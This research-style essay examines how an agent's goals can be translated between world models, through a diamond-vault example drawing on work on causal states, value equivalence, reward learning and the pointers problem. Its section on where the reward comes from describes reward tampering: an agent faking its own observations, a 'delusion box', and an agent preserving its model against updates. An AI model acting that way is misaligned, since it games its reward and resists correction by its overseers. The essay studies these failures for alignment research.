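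The choice of sensors limits what the target can preserve. Baisero and Amato give the extreme example of a system with only one possible observation, where every test has a probability of 1 and the predictions never change, whatever happens to the hidden state. In the vault, the camera can't distinguish diamond from glass, but adding the hardness test separates them. One could also count the observations of everyone who will ever live, including what people report to the agent. Even then, someone may care about the welfare of people from whom no news will ever come, and no choice of sensors would preserve that.

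A longer horizon can split cells but never merge them. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe grouping histories by their predictions for the next observation, then splitting the groups by their predictions for the next two, and so on, with causal states as the end of the sequence. They note that a simpler summary predicts equally well if only a limited stretch of the future matters. For example, if a glass replica turns cloudy after ten years, a target covering nine years of pictures puts it in the same cell as the diamond, while one covering eleven years separates them.

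Natural latents can become coarser as the time between observations grows. Wentworth and Lorell consider a process in which some features last and the rest get thoroughly mixed. They expect the natural latent between the first state and a much later one to contain only the lasting features. An agent that compares observations a century apart might therefore keep a stone's hardness but lose someone's mood on one afternoon.

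Actions are harder to handle because the agent's plans affect which ones occur. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) treats the actions in a test as interventions, so the prediction is about what would happen if the agent took them, whether or not it normally would. An alternative is to consider only actions the agent might take.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the number of cells depends on which actions the agent takes. The environment has a hidden bit that the agent sees through a noisy sensor. One action sets the bit at random and the other holds it fixed. If the agent may do anything, it can hold the bit for any number of steps and keep collecting evidence about it. Histories can then lead to infinitely many degrees of confidence,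 each with its own predictions, so there are infinitely many cells. With a simple controller that never holds the bit for more than two steps, the same environment has only five cells, plus one for actions that the controller never takes.

Similarly, in the five-place system, an agent that resets after every second float needs only three causal states, and an agent that never resets always sees 0 and needs only one.

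Requiring the statistic to predict only what the agent will observe under its current plan creates a feedback loop for values. Suppose the agent could test the stone's hardness but doesn't plan to. The statistic then merges diamond and glass, and both receive the diamond's utility. This leaves the agent no reason to test the stone, so the two stay merged. Requiring predictions for every possible action avoids the loop, but it also preserves differences that would show up only in experiments nobody would ever want to run.

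### A defence based on natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's work suggests giving up on predicting everything instead. They recommend that, to communicate, agents look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist and use words for those latents. A goal could then refer to one latent and ignore the others, so the wall's colour would cause no problem.

Human concepts may already fit this pattern. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what two observables have in common, so Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited capacity will tend to represent it. They also point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have already picked out the likely meanings. This is evidence that people's concepts tend to converge, but it does not show that everything people value is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge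 that agents would still have to learn which words refer to which latents.

Their observables also need not be sensor readings. In the gas example, they are the detailed states of two chunks of gas, which nobody measures in full. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, whose goal was to keep a region at a given temperature. If its classical and quantum models agree about two chunks of the gas, and the quantum model's latent explains what the chunks have in common, that latent determines the temperature. One could treat the stone in the vault the same way. Each half reveals what the whole stone is made of, so the material is plausibly an approximate natural latent over the two halves, even if the camera cannot detect it.

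But the theorem requires both models to give the same probabilities for the observables, and it allows for error only in mediation and redundancy. The vault's old model contains no replicas, so it gives zero probability to both halves being made of glass, while the new model gives this a positive probability. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim only that, when a theory changes, an old concept is sure to carry over insofar as the old theory correctly predicted the two parts of the world in question. An agent usually replaces its model because some of the model's predictions were wrong, and the guarantee does not cover the parts of the world that the model predicted incorrectly.

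## Predicting rewards

Baisero and Amato's load-carrying agent failed because its summary only had to predict what the agent would see. If the summary must also predict rewards, it has to record the load, because the reward for a delivery depends on it. Predicting rewards instead of observations could also keep useless detail out of the summary. If no reward depends on the colour of the vault's wall, the summary can leave the colour out.

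Zhu (2026) argues in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment, just as a model of the atmosphere used for weather forecasting includes what matters for the forecast and omits the rest. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that because an agent has limited capacity, predicting irrelevant details leaves less for predicting the consequences that affect its choices.

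### Summaries that predict observations, themselves or value

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, compare three ways to summarize an agent's history of observations and actions:

- An observation-predictive summary gives, for every action, the expected reward and the probability of each next observation. The agent must also be able to update it from the latest action and observation, without going back over the history.
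- A self-predictive summary gives, for every action, the expected reward and the probability of each value that the summary itself will take next.
- An optimal-value summary gives, for every action, the expected return if the agent takes that action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. Ni and colleagues call it a Q*-irrelevance abstraction, after the usual symbol for optimal values.

Every observation-predictive summary is also self-predictive, because it determines the probability of each next observation, and the current summary, the action and the next observation determine the next summary. Every self-predictive summary also predicts optimal value, because an agent that knows the expected reward now and the probability of each next summary can work out the expected reward one step later, then two steps later, and so on.

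Neither implication holds in reverse. A self-predictive summary need not be observation-predictive, because it can omit the colour of the wall, which an observation-predictive summary can't. An optimal-value summary need not be self-predictive either. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, one history leads to a reward of 9 today and nothing later, while another leads to nothing today and 10 tomorrow. If the agent discounts tomorrow's rewards by a factor of 0.9, both histories are worth 9. An optimal-value summary may merge them, but a self-predictive one can't, because it has to predict today's reward. Ni and colleagues also describe a still coarser summary that only determines the best action. If the best action is to keep the vault locked whether or not it contains anything, this summary need not record whether the vault is empty.

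A summary can predict its own next value and still be useless. For example, a summary that equals 0 after every history predicts itself perfectly but contains no information. Another requirement, such as predicting reward, has to make the summary distinguish between histories before self-prediction can preserve those distinctions.

In the load-carrying problem, predicting the immediate reward separates loaded from unloaded only at the ends of the corridor, where the rewards are. Self-prediction extends this distinction to earlier moments. One step from the unloading end, the loaded and unloaded cases lead to different next summaries, so they need different summaries there too. The same argument applies at each earlier step along the corridor.

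Combining self-prediction with optimal value also recovers the reward. Ni and colleagues prove that an action's expected reward is its optimal value minus the discounted optimal value of what follows. For the two histories above, this gives 9 − 0 = 9 and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, which are today's rewards. A system can therefore learn a self-predictive summary without separate training to predict reward.

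All of these summaries keep only the expected reward, so they can treat a certain reward of ½ and a fair gamble between 0 and 1 as the same. This makes no difference to an agent that maximizes expected total reward, but it could matter to a person who dislikes risk, unless the reward function already reflects that dislike.

### Value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues apply the same idea to the world model itself. Their definition uses the Bellman update, a standard step in calculating how good a policy is. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Let v be any function that gives each state a number, such as a provisional estimate of its value. The update replaces v(s) with

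T_π v(s) = E[ r(s,A) + γ v(S′) ],

where A is the action that the policy chooses in state s, r is the reward, S′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Repeating the update leads to the policy's true value function, whatever v the agent started from.

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions would get the same results from either model. Adding a policy or function can only rule out models. Grimm and colleagues prove that only the true model remains once the sets are rich enough, provided it was among the candidates.

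They also give a bound on how fast the choice narrows. Suppose the rewards are known and only the transition probabilities are in question. For m policies and k functions, none of them redundant, the set of acceptable models has a dimension of at most

|S| ( |S||A| − mk ),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. The dimension is the number of quantities that one can still vary independently.

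The vault has six states. Suppose the agent has two actions, cleaning the vault and leaving it alone, and the two policies are always to clean and never to clean. Each of the 12 combinations of state and action has six probabilities that add up to 1, so it has 5 free numbers, for a total of 60. With m = 2 and k = 2, the bound is 6 × (12 − 4) = 48. With k = 6, it is 6 × (12 − 12) = 0, which leaves only the true model.

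Suppose one function assigns 1 to every state, and the other assigns 1 to states with a diamond and 0 to the rest. The constant function adds no constraint, because the probabilities already have to sum to 1. The other function fixes 12 numbers, the probabilities that a diamond will be in the vault after each action in each state, leaving 48 of the original 60 free. An acceptable model can therefore be completely wrong about the wall's colour, or about whether a vault without a diamond is empty or contains a piece of glass.

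Other pairs of functions restrict the models more than the bound indicates. If no combination of the two functions is constant, each removes 12 dimensions, leaving at most 36. Five such functions are enough to identify the true model.

A requirement that only the true model can meet defeats the purpose of ignoring irrelevant detail. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, avoid this by requiring a model to reproduce only the true value function of each policy, not the update of every possible function. Many models can meet this requirement even when it covers all policies, and a plan that is optimal in any of them is optimal in the real environment. If the colour of the wall affects no policy's value, such a model can have the colour change in any way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes models of this general kind as deliberately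 misspecified, correct about value even where they are wrong about observations.

This freedom is harmless only for the reward the model was trained on. If the owner later turns out to care about the colour of the wall, the model may contain no useful information about it.

### Recent work on reward-relevant models

Training on value alone can also distort the probabilities that matter. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) study the training method of MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. The method penalizes the squared difference between the value of a predicted state and the value the agent later finds. They prove that this penalty can favour a wrong model when the model predicts by random sampling.

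Suppose cleaning the vault leaves the diamond in place with probability 0.9, and the state is worth 1 with the diamond and 0 without it. A model with the correct probability has an average penalty of 0.18, because its random prediction differs from the outcome 18% of the time. A model that always predicts a surviving diamond is wrong only 10% of the time, so its average penalty is 0.10. Training would therefore select the model in which cleaning is perfectly safe.

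Voelcker and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the variance in the model's own predictions. In the example, that reduces the correct model's penalty to 0.09 and leaves the other's at 0.10. They also prove that a model with no randomness can get values right one step ahead. In the example, it can do so by predicting a single state worth 0.9, even if no real state of the vault has that value. Such a model is adequate for choosing actions, but a translation has to work with an account of what states the world can be in, and the model gives a poor one.

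Two papers group states by their consequences for decisions. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a concept as a group of states across which each action has nearly the same optimal value, even if the states behave differently. Allowing small differences in value is useful for matching two world models. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a "minimal control state abstraction" as a grouping that cannot be made coarser without losing the ability to derive the optimal policy.

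Both papers and Zhu's account of generalist agents start from a decision problem that already includes a reward function. For an agent translating its values, the main problem is designing a suitable reward, which Zhu remarks is an important problem in itself.

### Where the reward comes from

Matching by prediction requires a target that both world models can predict, and "reward" can mean two things. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which encourages the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives.

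Suppose first that the reward is a function of the vault's state, equal to 1 if the vault contains a diamond and 0 otherwise. This is the true-value target again, and it has the same problem. The old function covers only four states, so someone would have to fill in zeros for the two glass states, but the translation was supposed to find those values.

If the reward is instead a signal, both models can predict it without that help. Suppose a device in the vault sends the agent a 1 whenever its camera detects a stone. Predicting this signal gives the same two cells as predicting the verdict of someone who approves whenever a stone is visible, so glass again gets the same utility as the diamond.

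Suppose the new model also has a state in which someone has rewired the device to send a 1 while the vault is empty. If the target is the signal alone, this state joins the cell that contains the stones. A camera picture would show that the vault was empty, so in this case the reward is a worse target than the agent's observations.

De Blanc's worry that an agent may manipulate its reward signal applies here. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. Two squares elsewhere on the grid let it add fake diamonds or rocks to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the highest observed reward by covering its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

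*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes a more general argument by Ring and Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let r < 1 be the average reward it expects without using one. With the box, the agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, so trying to use it is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent will therefore choose the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.91 if r is 0.9. If the box exists, exploration can raise P above that level. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

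A target that covers future rewards might separate glass from diamond, because fakes get found out. Suppose the device sends a signal once a year, and after ten years a jeweller examines the stone and switches the device off if the stone is glass. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a diamond has a return of 10 and a replica has a return of about 6.5. The old model predicts 10 for a diamond and 0 for an empty vault, so the replica matches neither exactly. The agent would at least know that it had found something its old goal didn't cover.

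This reply depends on which summary the agent uses. Suppose the agent could intercept the jeweller's report without losing any reward. Before the tenth year, a diamond and a replica have the same optimal value for every action, because the agent can always arrange to keep receiving the signal. An optimal-value summary merges them until the report is due. A self-predictive summary distinguishes them from the start, because it must also predict what happens if the agent lets the report through. But if nobody ever examines the stone, and no action affects the signal differently for glass and diamond, both summaries merge them permanently.

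Hibbard's own solution is to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the environment instead of its observations. A delusion box then doesn't raise utility, because filling a camera's view with diamonds doesn't add diamonds to the agent's model. But the utility function has to be defined before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard proposes that designers describe the relevant objects with text, images or other specifications, which the agent then matches to structures in its model. He accepts that a specification may match nothing. In the vault, a photograph of a diamond would match the diamond and the glass replica equally well.

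Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function can also stop matching the agent's model when the model changes. An agent might be 90% sure that the world is in state 1, and otherwise think it is in state 2. One model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models, a reward function that takes these numbers as input would encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its old model, or to make sure that the reward function changes along with the model. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its current model will always remain in use, and so has no reason to interfere with updates. This makes it easier to give the agent a better model, but someone still has to rewrite the reward function to fit.

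Basing utility on a learned model thus avoids the problems of a reward signal by making it a function of states again, but the agent did not know how to translate such a function.

### Predicting many possible rewards

A compromise is to require the summary to predict a family of possible reward functions. If one of them turns out to be right, the summary will already contain the distinctions that function depends on. The table shows some families for the six states of the vault. Each reward is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

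| Rewards to predict | Cells | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 2 | 0.918 |
| Diamond; any stone | 3 | 1.585 |
| Diamond; any stone; blue wall | 6 | 2.585 |
| Any stone; blue wall | 4 | 1.918 |

Three rewards are enough to separate all six states, so the third summary contains all the information about the vault. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives a general version of this result. An agent receives some data, keeps a summary, and later receives more data that determine which decision problem it faces. Suppose that whenever two sets of initial data support different beliefs about the world, the best strategy differs in at least one of the possible problems. Then, to act optimally in all of them, the agent needs a summary that distinguishes every pair of different beliefs. The smallest such summary is equivalent to the agent's full probability distribution over states.

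Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a similar conclusion about how the world changes. They consider agents that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of subgoals, and show how to recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agents' choices. In the vault, one could offer an agent two ways to succeed over many cleanings: the diamond survives at most k times, or more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one option. By varying k and noting where the agent switches, an observer can estimate the probability that a cleaning leaves the diamond in place.

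If the true probability is P, the estimate is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the greatest number of subgoals in sequence and δ is how far the agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction of the best. For P = ½, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075. With n = 10,001, it is at most about 0.0075. An agent that only pursues goals for the very next step is different: Richens and colleagues prove that its choices put no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

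Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and may act at random. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

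Using a larger family of rewards therefore doesn't determine what the rewards should be about. The last row of the table contains only rewards that a camera could determine, and it gives the same four cells as the camera picture, with glass and diamond still in the same cell. Separating them requires a reward that already treats them differently, and someone has to define that reward on the new model's states.

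The family does have one advantage when the old goal is ambiguous. "Diamond" and "any stone" agree in every state of the old model, so an agent could treat both as possible meanings of its old goal. If it gives them equal weight, a diamond is worth 1, glass is worth ½ and an empty vault is worth 0. The earlier plan that keeps the real diamond with probability 0.9 then scores 0.9, and the one that is certain to replace it with glass scores 0.5, so this time the agent chooses the first plan.

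The result depends on the weights, though. If the agent gave "any stone" a weight of 0.95, the glass would score 0.95 and win. The old goal doesn't determine those weights, because the two meanings never gave different results in the old model. To find out which meaning the owner intended, the agent needs evidence of how the owner would judge a glass replica.

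## Adding human judgments to what must be predicted

One way to obtain that evidence is to require the summary to predict human judgments J, which are people's evaluations of outcomes, as well as the agent's observations O. If people judge two outcomes differently, the summary has to distinguish them, without anyone having to list in advance which differences matter.

### When a judgment splits a cell

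With the target (O, J), two states share a cell only if they give the same probability to every combination of observation and judgment. For any state x,

P(O,J|x) = P(J|O,x) P(O|x).

Suppose the judgment depends on the state only through O, as it does when the judge sees just what the agent sees. Then P(J|O,x) = P(J|O), and

P(O,J|x) = P(J|O) P(O|x).

Because the factor P(J|O) is the same for every state, two states that predict the same observations also predict the same combinations of observations and judgments. Adding J therefore doesn't separate any such states.

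Two states can predict the same observations but differ in how likely the judge is to approve after some observation that can occur. They then give different probabilities to that observation together with approval, so they belong in different cells. The judgment J adds I(X;J|O) of information about the state X beyond what the observation O gives, and this is zero exactly when J depends on X only through O.

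So J adds distinctions only when the judge has access to something that O lacks. An owner who watches the vault's video feed has no such access. *The Pointers Problem* describes a more serious case. An AI system shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. A genocide is under way in one world, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. If a few pictures show news reports of mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low, and the system may conclude that people want killings kept out of the news.

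An agent that hears people speak may already have their judgments among its observations. If the jeweller is going to report to the agent, the report is part of O, and adding it again changes nothing. If the target covers every action the agent could take, it already includes any judgment the agent could ask for. Adding J therefore matters for agents that never receive people's reports, such as one with only a camera, and for judgments that nobody will make, such as a jeweller's opinion of a stone that no jeweller will ever examine.

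### The jeweller

Suppose a jeweller can examine whatever is in the vault by hand. The jeweller says "real" for 90% of diamonds and 20% of glass replicas, and never for an empty vault. Diamond and glass produce the same picture, but the jeweller is more likely to say "real" for diamond, so both of the camera's stone cells split into one for diamond and one for glass.

| Target | Cells | Size in bits | Loss |
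|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 4 | 1.918 | 1/6 |
| Picture and the verdict of an owner watching the video | 4 | 1.918 | 1/6 |
| Picture and the jeweller's verdict | 6 | 2.585 | 0 |
| The jeweller's verdict alone | 3 | 1.585 | 0 |

The loss is again the average variance of true utility within cells.

The jeweller doesn't have to be reliable for this to work. If diamond and glass are equally likely, one verdict supplies only 0.397 bits of the one bit needed to tell them apart, and three verdicts with independent errors would supply 0.745 bits. But the cells depend on the probabilities the model assigns to the verdict, which are different (0.9 and 0.2) even if no one asks the jeweller.

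Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test of whether experts have access to information missing from the recorded data. The test pairs cases with identical data and swaps the expert's decisions on them. If the expert has no extra information, swapping should make the decisions worse about as often as it makes them better.

They applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, using the nine characteristics in a standard risk score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the physicians' admission decisions made them less accurate in 42 pairs, more accurate in 2, and no different in the rest. The physicians evidently knew something that the nine characteristics don't include, possibly whether a patient takes blood thinners.

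The physicians were nevertheless less accurate overall, partly because they admitted many patients in order to miss almost no serious cases. They were right about 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right about 79%. A judge can therefore add distinctions to the existing data without being more accurate overall than a rule based on that data. The test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, which is only roughly true of hospital admission.

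### What the replica is worth

Separating the replica from the diamond does not give the replica a value. Suppose the old model also includes the jeweller, with the same odds as the new model of the jeweller saying "real" for a diamond and for an empty vault. Its diamond and empty states then match the new diamond and empty cells. A new glass cell predicts a picture of a stone and a 20% chance of "real", which no old state predicts. The agent can tell that its old goal didn't cover the replica, but it has no matching old state whose utility it could copy.

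It could use the old cell with the most similar predictions. An empty vault never produces a picture of a stone, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the replica's predictions to those of an empty vault is infinite. The divergence to the predictions of a diamond with the same wall is about 1.97 bits. The diamond is therefore the nearest match, and the replica gets a utility of 1, as it did before the jeweller arrived.

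If the target is the jeweller's verdict alone, the result depends on how the agent measures distance. If the agent uses the simple difference in approval rates, the replica at 0.2 is closer to an empty vault at 0 than to a diamond at 0.9. If it uses the same divergence as before, the diamond is still nearest, because the jeweller never calls an empty vault "real".

Another option is to score each outcome by its expected verdict, counting "real" as 1 and any other verdict as 0. The diamond gets 0.9, glass gets 0.2 and an empty vault gets 0. The table applies each method to the two earlier plans, one that keeps the diamond with probability 0.9 and one that is certain to replace it with glass.

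| Method | Diamond | Glass | Empty | Plan that probably keeps the diamond | Plan that substitutes glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest match, using picture and verdict | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Expected verdict | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Asking the owner about glass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Expected verdicts lead to the right choice here, but for a poor reason. The replica scores 0.2 only because the jeweller mistakes it for the diamond 20% of the time, and the owner may not want glass at all. An agent using these scores would prefer a guaranteed replica to any plan with less than about a 22% chance of keeping the diamond. It would also give a better replica a higher score, and one that fooled every judge would score at least as high as the diamond.

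Asking again avoids this because the agent puts a different question to a different person. The jeweller reported whether the stone seemed real, and now the owner says what a replica would be worth. The agent knows it has something to ask about because the split leaves a cell without a match. When it had to predict only the picture, it found a match for every cell and had no reason to ask.

The owner still has to understand the question. *The Pointers Problem* considers asking people to rank a system's possible actions instead of pictures. It points out that people can't work out all the effects of an action, may predict them wrongly, and may lack the concepts to describe them. Genetic engineering, for example, might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model of the world. Glass replicas are easy to explain to the owner, but a new model of physics could produce unmatched cells that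 are hard to explain.

### Joint and weighted targets

The jeweller's verdict alone gives the tidiest summary of the vault. It separates diamond, glass and nothing, and leaves out the colour of the wall. Relying on it in general would be risky, though, because different outcomes can receive the same odds. If the jeweller recognizes a diamond covered in grime only 20% of the time, a summary that predicts only the verdict puts the dirty diamond in the same cell as the glass. A picture that shows the grime would separate them.

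Predicting O and J jointly avoids these mergers, but a limited summary may drop the distinction that J was supposed to add. The picture and one verdict give 2.183 bits about the vault's state, and only 0.265 of those bits come from the verdict. The picture shows the wall's colour without error, so the information bottleneck keeps the colour at any β above 1, but it begins to separate diamond from glass only when β reaches about 2, or about 3.5 if one stone in a hundred is glass.

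The joint target also can't use a judgment as a hint about which parts of O matter. For any summary T of the state,

I(T;O,J) = I(T;O) + I(T;J|O).

If the judgment depends on the state only through O, the last term is zero. The information bottleneck then gives the same result with or without J, at every β.

A hint of this kind can still be valuable. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms that looked for collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. All eight algorithms predicted a collapse for 148 of the patients. Among these, the radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of the patients without a collapsed lung and missed 7% to 27% of those with one. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their verdicts couldn't have split any exact cell. They used differences in the X-rays that the algorithms had missed.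 Some of the gain may reflect reading habits that radiologists share, since the reference answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists.

A weighted target can take such hints into account. It looks for the summary that minimizes

I(X;T) − β_O I(T;O) − β_J I(T;J),

with separate weights for observations and judgments. With β_O = 0.5 and β_J = 5, for example, keeping the wall's colour costs one bit and earns back only half a bit, so the summary drops it. The verdict's weight is high enough to keep diamond and glass at least partly apart.

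Experiments with rewards in place of judgments suggest that the weights matter a great deal in practice. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model by predicting both images and rewards. Because an image contains thousands of numbers and a reward is only one, the image error was about a hundred times larger and dominated training. In a task where a robot arm had to pull up a lever, the resulting model wrongly linked the arm's movements to the lever's and predicted rewards incorrectly. Raising the weight on rewards to 10 or 100 made learning much more efficient. Training on rewards alone did badly because they carried too little information.

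A yes-or-no verdict would be just as small compared with a camera image, and people give verdicts far less often than a simulator gives rewards. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) addresses the same imbalance differently, with a model that learns which parts of an image to attend to and reconstructs only those parts. To keep it from ignoring everything, the model is also trained to predict the agent's last action from the change in its observations. This improved performance when the background was distracting. But the method favours whatever the agent can control, so it doesn't train the model to keep a feature that reveals a replica if the robot's movements don't affect that feature.

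The weighted target also misses some distinctions, because it includes O and J as separate predictions. Suppose an agent has no camera and observes only which member of a household gives the verdict. Anna approves of the vault if its wall is blue, and Ben approves if it is grey. Each answers half the time. Whatever the colour, the probability that Anna answers is ½, and so is the probability of approval. Neither prediction depends on the wall, so the weighted target merges blue and grey for any choice of weights. The joint target separates them, because approval from Anna means blue and approval from Ben means grey.

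Economists would describe this household's verdict, taken alone, as a garbling of the observation, meaning that adding noise to O could reproduce the verdict's odds in every state. By Blackwell's theorem, as *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources (2026)* presents it, every decision maker prefers one source to another exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. That settles which source to choose when an agent can have only one. For an agent that will have both, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* argues for looking at their joint value.

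### Whose judgments, and about what

Telling outcomes apart requires different qualifications from valuing them. The jeweller can tell diamond from glass, but the owner, who can't, decides what to want. An agent could therefore use one group of judges to split cells and another to assign values.

A summary that predicts each judge's verdict separately keeps every distinction that any of them draws. Takahashi favours this kind of diversity because people with different concerns notice different errors. However, the summary can become large. If ten people each sort outcomes into two groups in their own way, they could divide a model into as many as 1,024 cells.

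Pooling the verdicts keeps the summary smaller but can erase distinctions. If the agent doesn't know whether Anna or Ben answered, a blue wall and a grey one both get 50% approval, just as they would if nobody cared about the colour. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information, such as who answered, that affects people's answers but isn't available to the system learning from them. In their example, a company asks students whether its college-admissions chatbot should mention a grant for low-income applicants. Most of its customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which greatly harms the students who need it.

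Asking each person more than one question can recover some of what pooling loses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough, under mild assumptions, to work out the population's mix of preferences. In the household, the agent could ask the same unnamed person about the wall and about a blue sample card. The two answers always agree if the wall is blue and always differ if it is grey.

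Some disagreement is only noise, which weakens the distinctions in a summary without adding new ones. Suppose half of a panel of jewellers answer at random. A verdict from an unidentified member is then "real" for 70% of diamonds and 35% of replicas. The exact cells don't change, but the verdict provides only 0.091 bits of information about which stone it is, and the β needed to separate the stones rises from about 2 to about 8. If the agent knows which kind of jeweller answered, the verdict provides 0.199 bits on average.

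Deciding what counts as noise is difficult. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a finding that people labelling text gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks, and evidence that people's moral values systematically affect what they judge offensive. Older methods assume that each item has one true label and treat all disagreement as error, which is reasonable for the jewellers but not for Anna and Ben. Newer methods predict each person's answer or the whole distribution of answers.

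Collecting every person's answer doesn't guarantee that a system will represent their disagreement. *Diverging Preferences (2024)* examines reward models, learned functions that score outputs by predicting human preferences. When people disagreed about which of two answers was better, the models still scored one above the other by about as much as when people agreed, even after training on everyone's labels.

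The questions also affect which distinctions the statistic keeps. *Hidden Consensus (2026)* covers 107 prompts, each with several possible responses judged by three people. For 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one response. Asking only for the best response would hide this. In one comparison, three types of response ranked A, B, C when only single winners were counted, but B, A, C when every response that a majority accepted was counted.

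The ranking learned from people's pairwise comparisons also depends on which alternatives are available. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual way of learning scores from pooled comparisons ranks outcomes by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an outcome to the alternatives. Suppose 60% of judges prefer a diamond to an emerald and an emerald to a chipped emerald, while the other 40% prefer the emerald to the chipped emerald and the chipped emerald to the diamond. The diamond ranks above the emerald when those are the only two outcomes, but adding the chipped emerald puts the intact emerald first.

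| Outcome | Score without the chipped emerald | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Emerald | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chipped emerald | – | 0.2 |

Adding the chipped emerald moves the intact emerald ahead of the diamond, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outcomes with many near-copies. It requires a measure of how similar two outcomes are, so someone has to decide which differences count as small before the judges compare any outcomes.

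## When genuine outcomes and convincing fakes get the same judgment

The jeweller's verdict distinguishes diamond from glass only because the jeweller calls diamonds "real" more often than replicas. Suppose someone keeps improving the replicas. The table covers only vaults that contain a stone. Diamond and glass are equally likely, and the jeweller calls 90% of diamonds "real".

| Replicas the jeweller calls "real" | Bits one verdict gives about which stone it is | β needed to separate the stones |
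|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.397 | about 2 |
| 60% | 0.091 | about 8 |
| 80% | 0.014 | about 50 |
| 90% | 0 | no β is high enough |

The replica in the last row is a convincing fake. It is a worse outcome than the genuine stone but receives the same judgment. Both stones give the same odds for the judgment, so a minimal sufficient summary built to predict it must put them in one cell, and the agent must give them the same utility.

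Asking the jeweller again doesn't help. If every verdict is equally likely for both stones, a thousand verdicts contain no more information about which stone it is than one does. Adding the camera picture doesn't help either if the stones look alike on camera.

### The pointers problem

The owner wants a diamond, not just a vault that the jeweller approves of. *The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 post by John Wentworth, makes the general point that what people value depends on the true values of latent variables in their world models, not on their estimates of them. In the case of the genocide that no picture shows, the person's estimates are the same for both worlds, but they would still much prefer the one without the killings.

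If someone's utility u(Z) depends on latent variables Z and they see only D, the best they can report is the estimate E[u(Z)|D]. Worlds with the same D get the same estimate, however much they differ in Z, so an agent that learns from these reports learns a function of D.

Showing people more can make D more informative, but people may never learn some of Z. A person may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. In a later review of the post, Wentworth gives the example of paying to have one's name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If someone removes the plaque just before launch, the customers never learn of it, but they haven't got what they paid for. Watching what people do doesn't supply the missing information, because their choices also depend only on their estimates.

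An AI system designed to help such a person will inherit the mistakes in their world model if it uses that model. If it uses a better one, the variables the person cares about, such as the happiness of ghosts, may not appear in it. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another world model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

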